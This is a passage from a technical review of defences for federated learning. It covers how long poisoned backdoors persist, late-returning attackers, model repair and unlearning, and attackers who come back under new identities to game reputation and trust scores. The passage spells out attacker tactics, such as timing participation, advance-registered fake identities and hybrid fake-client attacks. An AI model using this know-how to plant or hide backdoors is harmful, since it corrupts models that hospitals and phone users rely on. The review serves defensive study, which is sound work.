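| Unusual natural examples | 0 | 0 | 198 | 184 |
| Optimised pattern (A3FL) | 299 | 299 | 40 | 78 |
| Optimised pattern (IBA) | 299 | 299 | 299 | 299 |

The zeros are for attacks with success rates below 50% near the end of the attack period, so they don't mean that the model forgot a successful backdoor at once. The figure of 299 means the backdoor lasted until the experiment ended.

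The results for optimised triggers on CIFAR-10 are harder to interpret because attackers design these triggers to exploit weaknesses the model already has. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers could succeed up to 60% of the time before any poisoning. That is already above the 50% threshold, so a long lifespan doesn't prove that the poisoned updates caused a lasting change. Removing the attackers' contributions also wouldn't fix weaknesses that existed before the attack.

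Other attackers needed less access. In *SPA* (2025), three malicious clients attacked for 100 rounds. With no defence in place, their backdoor's success rate then stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), the server removed the attackers after 400 rounds. A new type of backdoor remained effective for over 1,000 rounds, while two older types gradually faded. Even one client may be enough, since a single malicious client's backdoor in *DOPA* (2025) succeeded nearly 100% of the time throughout 2,000 rounds under two common defences.

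A backdoor's measured lifespan also depends on the success-rate threshold researchers choose. In *STAIN-FL* (2026), the success rate was above 50% in only 1 to 10 rounds after the attack, depending on the settings, but above 25% in 272 to 387 rounds. An operator who considered 25% unacceptable would call the same backdoor durable.

Lowering the server's learning rate reduces how far a client can move the model, but it also slows recovery. Dao and colleagues found that a rate of 0.1 delayed a fixed-pattern backdoor and then made it last longer. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6.

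A successful backdoor may also help the attacker pass probation. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) models the backdoor's contribution to client updates as rising quickly, peaking, and then shrinking towards zero because the model has learned the backdoor and has little left to correct. At that point, updates from poisoned data look much like clean ones. A client that starts passing every test therefore hasn't necessarily stopped attacking, since its backdoor may already be in the model.

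### Readmission near the end of training

An attacker that returns late in training leaves honest clients little time to repair the model. Tolpegin and colleagues also tested attackers that took part only from round 75 onwards. The model's recall for the targeted class (the share of that class's images it classified correctly) fell sharply in rounds with many attackers and recovered in rounds with fewer. Final recall therefore depended heavily on who took part in the last round. If that round included at least one attacker, recall was an average of 12.1 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24.5 points lower on Fashion-MNIST. In the worst case, where the attackers relabelled coats as shirts, recall was 51.5% instead of 89.6%.

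If five of 50 clients are malicious and the server draws five clients per round, the chance that the last round includes an attacker is 42%. If the server had excluded all five attackers and then readmitted one, the chance would be about 11%. An attacker could raise this chance by being available more often than other clients. Tolpegin and colleagues point out that phones may train only while charging and on wi-fi, so attackers could choose hours when few honest phones are available.

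A client readmitted ten rounds before the end would train only about once on average in this setting. An honest client would contribute one update, but a malicious client's update could do the most damage this late in training. A server can protect the model against label flipping by keeping readmitted clients out of the last few rounds. This wouldn't reliably remove a backdoor, which can survive hundreds of honest rounds. Late readmission also leaves less time to discover an attack before the model goes into use.

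### Removing past updates

Excluding an attacker again doesn't remove what it has already added to the model. Liu and Papadimitratos therefore subtract a blacklisted vehicle's past contributions in FedTrident. *Dual-Phase Federated Deep Unlearning via Weight-Aware Rollback and Reconstruction* (2025) gives a simple formula for this kind of subtraction:

$$\Delta M' = \frac{\Delta M - p\,\Delta U}{1-p}$$

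Here $\Delta M$ is the total change to the model, $\Delta U$ is the removed client's total update and $p$ is its weight.

The formula is exact for a single round. In the first section's example, client C had a 20% weight and moved its copy of the parameter from 1.00 to −3.00, which lowered the average to 0.31. The total change was −0.69, of which C contributed 0.20 × −4.00 = −0.80, so the corrected change is (−0.69 + 0.80)/0.8, or about 0.14. Adding this to the old value gives 1.14, the weighted average of A and B alone.

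Over several rounds, subtraction can overcorrect because the honest clients have already reacted to the attack. Suppose the server excludes C after one round, and A and B then close half the gap between 0.31 and their preferred value of 1.14, bringing the parameter to about 0.73. Removing C's contribution now adds 0.83 and overshoots to about 1.55. Liu and Papadimitratos include a term for such knock-on effects in their derivation, then simplify the formula to reduce computation.

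Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, avoid this problem by rebuilding the model from the beginning without the detected attackers. The server stores every shared model and every client's update during the original training. For most rounds of the rebuild, it estimates what each remaining client would have sent:

$$\hat{g} = \bar{g} + H(\hat{w} - \bar{w})$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is the client's stored update, $\bar{w}$ is the stored model that the client trained, and $\hat{w}$ is the rebuilt model for the same round. $H$ describes how the client's update changes with the model.

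In the example, A and B together sent an update of about 0.42 when the parameter was 0.31. Because they close half of any gap, their update shrinks by 0.5 for every unit the parameter rises. If the rebuilt parameter is already 1.14, which is 0.83 higher, the formula gives an update of 0.42 − 0.5 × 0.83, or about zero, so the parameter stays where it should.

For a real model, the server must approximate the effect of $H$ from rounds in which it has both an old update and a new one. It therefore requests real updates from clients in the first 20 rounds, the last five and every tenth round in between. It also requests one whenever its estimate for a client looks implausibly large. In a 2,000-round rebuild, the fixed schedule requires real training in 222 rounds, which is 89% less work for clients than full retraining.

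Cao and colleagues measured an average saving of 88% in a test with 100 clients, 40 of them malicious. FedRecover and full retraining both cut the backdoor's success rate on handwritten digits from 100% to 1%, with a test error of 7%. Replaying stored updates without correcting them produced models little better than random guessing.

In tests of untargeted poisoning, FedRecover also did about as well as retraining when the detector wrongly flagged up to half of the honest clients. But the retraining excluded those clients too, so this doesn't show that losing them was harmless.

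FedRecover's records took up to 200 gigabytes of storage in the experiments. Cao and colleagues estimate that they would take about 100 terabytes for a million clients that each take part in 100 rounds with a small image classifier. Like FLForensics, FedRecover doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation.

### Repair with a developer in charge, or with slow devices

*FedDebug* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) leaves more of the decision to a person. The server records the models and performance figures that clients send, and a developer can step through past rounds in a simulation while the real training continues. To find a faulty client, the system feeds random images to the clients' models and looks for the one whose neurons respond most differently from the others. When the developer removes that client, the system recalculates the model for the affected round without it and continues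 training from there.

FedDebug bars a removed client from future rounds by default, but the developer can readmit it. This option suits a hospital that has corrected its labels, though Gill and colleagues don't provide a test for when a client is ready to return.

The system always found a single faulty client when all of that client's labels were wrong. With 40% of the labels wrong, it succeeded in about 58% or 88% of tests, depending on the model design. Recording the data made each round take 1.2% longer. The experiments were designed to measure overhead and fault-finding, not the accuracy of repaired models. The faults were all wrong labels, and a backdoor could be harder to find this way because random images are unlikely to contain the trigger.

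*FedHAN* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses federations in which some devices are slow or can train only a smaller version of the model. The server doesn't wait for every client. It fills in the missing parts of an update from the client's earlier updates and gives older information less weight. After detecting attackers, it goes back $m$ rounds to a clean model and rebuilds from there, using estimates like FedRecover's and occasional real updates.

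This requires much less storage than a full history. With 50 clients, 20 updates per round and $m = 50$, the server would store the equivalent of about 1,200 copies of the model. A full record of 2,000 rounds with all 50 clients would need about 100,000 copies. In the experiments, recovery reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 12.7%. This is well above the 1% that FedRecover achieved on handwritten digits, but the tests differed too much for a fair comparison.

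FedHAN depends on $m$ being large enough to reach a model from before the attack. Cao and colleagues point out that a server usually doesn't know when an attack began, so FedRecover starts from the beginning.

### Saving the model before a client returns

A readmitted client can't start a new attack before the round in which it returns, so the server can save the shared model at readmission as a checkpoint. If the client attacks later, the server restores the checkpoint and repeats the rounds since then without that client, much as FPP goes back to an approved model after a bad round.

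Suppose the server readmits a client after round 1,500 and catches it attacking after round 1,600. The remaining clients would have to train in the following number of rounds:

| Repair | Rounds of real training |
|---|---|
| Retrain from the beginning | 1,600 |
| FedRecover from the beginning | About 182 |
| Restore the checkpoint and retrain | 100 |
| Restore the checkpoint and estimate most updates | About 32 |

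The estimates use FedRecover's standard schedule and leave out the extra training it triggers when an estimated client update looks implausible. The last option combines two methods and would need testing, although FedHAN's partial rebuild is similar.

Restoring the checkpoint saved before readmission and retraining from it requires less work from clients than FedRecover if the server catches the attacker within about 180 rounds. Restoring a checkpoint also works with secure aggregation, because the server needs only the shared model. A checkpoint of the small classifier in Cao and colleagues' storage estimate would take about one megabyte, so a server could save one before every readmission.

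Published repair methods support the idea that the starting point matters. The survey *Federated Unlearning* (2024) describes FedEraser, which corrects only the updates made after the removed client joined. In *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026), the server rebuilds the model from snapshots of earlier training windows. If it detects an attacker in the first window, it can't rebuild the model because it has no earlier snapshot.

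A server can also choose a checkpoint based on how much influence a client has had. *SIFU* (2022) tracks an upper limit on each client's influence and restarts from the last model saved before that influence exceeded a set budget. The simple limit from the start of this section could serve a similar purpose. With a budget of 0.5, a client at full weight would exceed it on its sixth update, and a client on probation on its 46th. Readmitting a client at low weight therefore gives the server more time before the model needs repair, but the budget would have to be small enough to rule out a useful backdoor.

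Restoring a checkpoint undoes only the changes made after it was saved. If the client planted a backdoor before its first exclusion, the checkpoint contains that backdoor. The server should therefore repair the model before saving the checkpoint and readmitting the client. The repair might also make a returning attacker easier to detect, because planting the removed backdoor again should produce the strong early signal described in the three-phase model.

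The server must also discover the attack while it still has the checkpoint. Tracing a known error can identify the attacker after deployment, but restoring the checkpoint at that point means withdrawing a model that people already use. Restoring a checkpoint also discards all the updates from honest clients since it was saved.

The table compares what each kind of repair requires:

| Repair | Records on the server | Starting point | Work for remaining clients |
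|---|---|---|---|
| FL-WBC | None | Current model | Noise during normal training |
| Subtraction, as in FedTrident | Removed client's updates | Current model | None for the subtraction itself |
| FedRecover | All shared models and client updates | Initial model | Real training in about 11% of rounds |
| FedDebug | Client models and performance figures | Round with the fault | Retraining from the next round |
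| FedHAN | Updates from the last $m$ rounds, plus recent data for every client | Model from $m$ rounds earlier | Real training early on and at intervals |
| Checkpoint at readmission | One shared model | Model before the client returned | Retraining since readmission |

### Can a cleared client recover its lost contribution?

Most research on repair doesn't cover cases where the server removes a client's contribution and later finds that the client was honest. *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026), for instance, defines the task as removing the detected clients and eliminating their contribution.

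Reversible unlearning offers a partial solution. In *Unlearning through Knowledge Overwriting*, Zhong, Bao and colleagues (2025) freeze the original model and train a small set of extra parameters, called adapters, on the remaining clients' data. The server adds adapters only to the layers that change most during local training. The adapters overwrite what the model learned from the removed client, and removing the adapters restores the original model, including that client's contribution. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) describes another method, RFUL, that also lets clients erase their contributions and reinstate them later without retraining from scratch.

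Removing the adapters would also undo whatever they had since learned from other clients. If the server had used the same adapters to remove the contributions of an honest client and two attackers, taking them off to restore the honest client's contributions would also restore the attackers'. The server would need separate adapters for each client, or would have to train new ones that overwrite only the attackers' contributions.

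These methods can restore only what was once in the model, so they can't restore an honest client's updates that the server rejected before aggregation. If the server saved those updates, it could in principle use FedRecover to rebuild the model with the cleared client included. Cao and colleagues didn't test this, and it would require a complete set of records. Adding the old updates directly to the current model would be risky, because the client calculated them for earlier versions.

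If the client sent no updates while it was suspended, the server can't work out what it would have contributed, even from a full archive. Only new training can make up for that. The server could select the cleared client more often for a while if it was confident that the client was honest. A hospital with rare cases might then regain much of its influence on the final model, since recent updates tend to matter most, but only if it returned early enough to take part in several rounds. Patients who used the model in the meantime would already have gone without the benefit of the hospital's data.

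## Can an excluded attacker come back under a new identity?

An excluded attacker can come back under a new identity if identities are easy to obtain and the server trusts newcomers. Such an attacker has no reason to wait out a suspension or rebuild its trust score, so a readmission rule constrains only the clients that keep their identity. A federation can prevent this by distrusting newcomers, charging for identities or checking who is behind each one, but these measures burden honest clients too. Where devices are anonymous and the server keeps no history, even a permanent ban has no effect beyond the current round.

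### When is a new identity better than waiting?

Researchers call it whitewashing when someone sheds a bad record by registering again. In the related Sybil attack, one attacker runs many identities at once. If registration is free, whitewashing doesn't pay as long as

$$T_{\text{new}} \le T_{\text{old}}(w)$$

where $T_{\text{new}}$ is a newcomer's starting trust, $w$ is the number of rounds that registration takes, and $T_{\text{old}}(w)$ is the trust that the excluded client could regain in those rounds.

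Some published settings fail this condition by a wide margin. In the experiment by Shrestha and Joshi, every client starts with a trust score of 0.60. Under Shrestha's earlier staged policy, a client whose score falls below 0.25 is excluded for two rounds and becomes a full member again in round 8 at the earliest, or round 4 with the later formula. A newcomer with a score of 0.60 is a full member in round 1. The policy also caps a penalised client's trust at 0.60, the newcomer's starting score, for five rounds.

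A newcomer would outrank most established clients, since honest clients' trust settled near 0.48. When a round has too few places, the staged policy admits the clients with the highest trust first. If a round had ten places, an attacker with ten new identities could take them all, and the server would then compare the attacker's updates only with one another. The policy also lets the most trusted client in a cluster combine the others' updates, so a newcomer could get that role. The attacker could register the identities in advance, because an idle client's trust decays by only 2% per round. A newcomer's trust would stay above 0.40, the level needed for full membership, for 20 idle rounds.

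These problems come from combining settings from two papers, and nobody has tested the combination. Shrestha and Joshi assumed authenticated identities and left Sybil attacks for separate study. Other rules have the same weakness, however:

| Rule | Newcomer's starting score | What an excluded or penalised client gains by registering again |
|---|---|---|
| Staged policy, starting trust of 0.60 | Above the typical honest client | Full membership at least three to seven rounds sooner |
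| FPP | 1, the maximum | Nine good rounds' worth of reputation, after ten bad rounds |
| FedTrident | 0.80 out of 1 | Escape from a permanent blacklist |
| DROP, zero rule | No penalty, the best possible score | Six clean rounds' worth of credit, in the earlier example with two flags |
| Co-utility | 0, the minimum | Nothing |

Assumpcao and Villas describe FPP's starting value as an optimistic view in which every client is trustworthy. DROP is a less obvious case. Its floor stops clients from saving up credit, which also means newcomers have no credit to earn.

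### Making newcomers pay their dues

The last row of the table comes from Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, who chose a starting reputation of 0 to discourage whitewashing and Sybil attacks. Their system resets negative reputations to 0, so an old identity is never worse than a new one. But the server may discard updates from low-reputation participants without examining them. An honest newcomer would probably take about as long to build a reputation as the reformed participant in their simulation, which needed about 260 rounds.

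Friedman and Resnick (1999; journal version 2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, showed that some disadvantage to newcomers is unavoidable when people can freely take new identities. They were writing about online communities such as auction sites and support forums. In their model, players meet in random pairs and each decides whether to cooperate. Each gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if neither does. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2 and leaves the partner with −1. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but players can change their names at any time.

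If names were permanent, players could cooperate with newcomers and punish anyone who had cheated in the previous round. With free name changes, a cheater would escape punishment by returning as a newcomer. The community can prevent this by letting established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. A cheater who takes a new name has to accept this treatment again, which cancels the gain from cheating.

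Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. The best average payoff per round is about

$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of players who leave and are replaced each round. With permanent names it would be close to 1. The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the players change each round and 14% if a quarter do.

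The dues are this low because cheating gains a player only one extra point. An attacker that plants a backdoor may gain far more than an honest client gets from a round of training, so a federation would need much higher dues to deter it.

A modest starting score can still limit the influence of fake clients. In *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026), participants vote on whether to accept a new model, and each new identity starts with a reputation of 0.5. When 300 fake identities made up 30% of the network, voting weighted by reputation was correct 84.2% of the time. Accuracy was 62.8% when each new identity had to complete five seconds of computation before voting, and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed initial stake. The five-second requirement is a weak barrier because one processor could meet it for all 300 identities in 25 minutes. The advantage of reputation depends on the fakes having no record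 of useful work, so it would shrink if they built one before voting.

### Fees and deposits

An operator can also charge for each identity. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats will keep out people who have less money or less to gain. This would be a serious problem for a phone keyboard, whose users get little from any one round of training.

A refundable deposit burdens honest clients less. Friedman and Resnick note that it requires a central authority to decide who has misbehaved, which many online communities would distrust. A federated server already makes this decision, though sometimes wrongly.

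Under Shrestha's policy, a client loses 10% of its deposit only after two strikes in five rounds. An attacker that changes identity after each first strike would lose no money if it could withdraw the old deposit. Shrestha lists functions for registration, round records, rewards and penalties, but none for withdrawals, so it is unclear how much an attacker would lose by abandoning an identity.

Suppose instead that the server keeps the whole deposit of any client that leaves with a strike against it. An attacker that abandons an identity after every flag then loses an average of

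$$\frac{d}{1-d}$$

deposits for each poisoned update that the detector misses. At the detection rates that Shrestha and Joshi measured, this is about 23 deposits with moderate heterogeneity and eight with severe heterogeneity. If the detector caught only 30% of poisoned updates, it would be less than half a deposit. As with trust scores, a deposit adds little protection to a weak detector.

An honest client would lose nothing under this rule if it stayed and cleared the strike with later good updates. If it lost a deposit at every flag instead, it would lose about two deposits over 20 updates at a false-flag rate of 9.7%, and nearly five at 23.1%.

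### What fake and compromised clients cost

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the cost of creating fake clients with that of taking over real ones. It assumes that an attacker can buy control of a hacked device for $1 and that 1% of such devices run the target application. A fake client therefore costs $1, because any hacked device can run it. A compromised client with real data costs $100, because the attacker has to buy 100 devices to find one that runs the application.

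They also tested a hybrid attack, in which the attacker takes over a few real clients and uses their data to train an image generator. The generator then supplies realistic data for many fake clients. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 when about 20% of clients were malicious and the server used the coordinate-wise median. Accuracy is the highest the model reached during training.

| Attack | Malicious clients | Assumed cost | Accuracy |
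|---|---|---|---|
| Fake clients only | 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| Hybrid | 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| Hybrid | 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| Compromised clients only | 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Guessing would give 10%, so compromising one client made the fakes almost as damaging as 200 compromised clients. Banning that client afterwards would achieve little, because the attacker would already have its data.

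If the detector caught 95.8% of poisoned updates and the server banned each client at its first flag, getting one update past the detector would cost the attacker about $23 with fake clients and $2,300 with compromised ones. The prices are assumptions and the detection rate comes from a different attack, but the hundredfold difference shows how much a ban's value depends on keeping fake clients out. Mozaffari and colleagues say that applications such as Gboard and Apple's Siri are properly protected against fake clients, while applications built on third-party software may not be.

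### Refusing a client that reconnects

In *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning*, Szeląg, Chin and colleagues (2025) tested attackers that return after the server disconnects them. Twenty clients spent 50 rounds training a model to predict diabetes from survey answers. The attackers first sent random noise. After the server detected and disconnected them, they immediately reconnected and switched to the stealthier ALIE attack.

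To keep them out, Szeląg and colleagues used identity-based identification, which works as follows:

1. The server creates a public master key and a secret one.
2. A client sends the server a string that serves as its identity, and the server uses the master keys to generate a secret key for that string.
3. Whenever the client connects, the server sends it a random challenge, which the client can answer correctly only if it has the secret key.
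4. The server remembers the identities of clients it has disconnected and refuses to let them back in.

With Krum, this check raised the final accuracy from 50.5%, no better than flipping a coin, to 74.0%. With a trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter before averaging, it raised the accuracy from 58.1% to 74.6%.

The experiment shows how much damage reconnecting attackers can do, but the proposed solution works only if they can't change their identity. A correct answer proves that the client has the key for a particular string, but the client could still have joined before under a different one. In this implementation the client supplies the string itself, so an attacker could presumably send a new one and receive a new key. Szeląg and colleagues expect the method to work best in settings such as cloud systems, where identities are harder to change.

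Clients also have to trust whoever issues the keys, because the holder of the secret master key can generate any client's key and impersonate that client. Finally, the system can refuse a client only after detecting it, and the refusal is permanent, so an honest client that the server disconnects by mistake can't return either.

### Identities that someone has checked

A trusted organisation can stop a client from inventing a new identity by checking who it is. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) give this job to a credential issuer, such as a hospital licensing board. The issuer checks a hospital's licence and signs a digital credential for it, and the system accepts updates only from hospitals with one.

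Tertulino and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts deaths in hospital, with patient records split across ten simulated hospitals. The credential check rejected every fake client, and the model performed normally even when 60% of participants were fake. Three robust aggregation rules failed when half the participants were fake clients that trained on real records with flipped labels. The check did not stop hospitals with valid credentials from flipping their own labels, but combining it with the coordinate-wise median protected against both attacks.

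The design also lets the issuer readmit a hospital after revoking its credential, by signing a new one. The system accepts the new credential but rejects any that the hospital obtained before the revocation.

This works only if the issuer is honest and never gives an excluded hospital a second identity. *LiFeChain* (2025), a system for networks of small devices, addresses dishonest issuers by recording every enrolment on a blockchain, where a fake one would leave a trace. It also puts the identities of detected attackers on a revocation list.

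Phone users may not want the server to know who they are. Friedman and Resnick proposed having an intermediary check each person's real identity and certify only one pseudonym per person for each community. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the pseudonym without seeing it. A server could then enforce a ban without learning whom it had banned, although an attacker could still borrow other people's identities. However, a lasting pseudonym lets the server link a client's updates across rounds, which Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues consider a requirement for attacks that infer a client's private data.

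### Bringing back a compromised client

A compromised client has a genuine identity, so it passes all these checks. Banning it punishes the owner for someone else's attack. If the owner removes the malware and fixes the weakness that let the attacker in, readmission makes sense. The client should also get a new key, because the attacker may have copied the old one and could use it from another machine.

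NVFlare, Nvidia's widely used framework, lets an operator block a client with the command `disable-client`, according to its *System Command* documentation. The server then rejects the client's attempts to register or to signal that it is running, even after the server restarts. The command `enable-client` lifts the block, and the client can rejoin at its next attempt. Blocking a client doesn't revoke its certificate, so an operator who suspects that an attacker has copied the client's credentials would need to replace them separately.

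The open-source framework Flower has a mode in which the operator registers each client's public key in advance. Flower's *Authenticate SuperNodes* guide warns that unregistering a client in this mode can't be undone, and that the client needs a new key pair to connect again. This suits a client whose key may have leaked, but an operator who wants the client's history to follow it would have to record which new key replaced the old one. Flower's default mode checks signatures to prevent impersonation but lets any client connect.

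In both frameworks, these commands leave readmission to the operator's judgement. The commands act on a named client or key, and their documentation specifies no waiting period, trust threshold or probation.

### When the server keeps no history

An operator training a model across millions of phones may have no client records to act on. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes a cross-device setting in which the server uses no client identifiers. Every client therefore appears new, and the server can't favour established ones.

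*A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) attributes this partly to privacy requirements, but mainly to the size of the population. If 1,000 phones out of ten million take part in each round, a given phone trains once in 10,000 rounds on average. Even if the server could identify the phone, a two-round suspension would almost never keep it out of a round it would otherwise have joined, and its trust score would be badly out of date by the time it trained again. Németh and colleagues criticise researchers for proposing reputation schemes for such systems, since a server can't implement them without access to clients' past behaviour.

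In such a system, an exclusion lasts only for the current round. The server has to rely on controls over which devices can join and on limits that apply to every update. If the controls keep out fake devices, an attacker has to compromise real phones, but it can reuse those phones whenever the server selects them.
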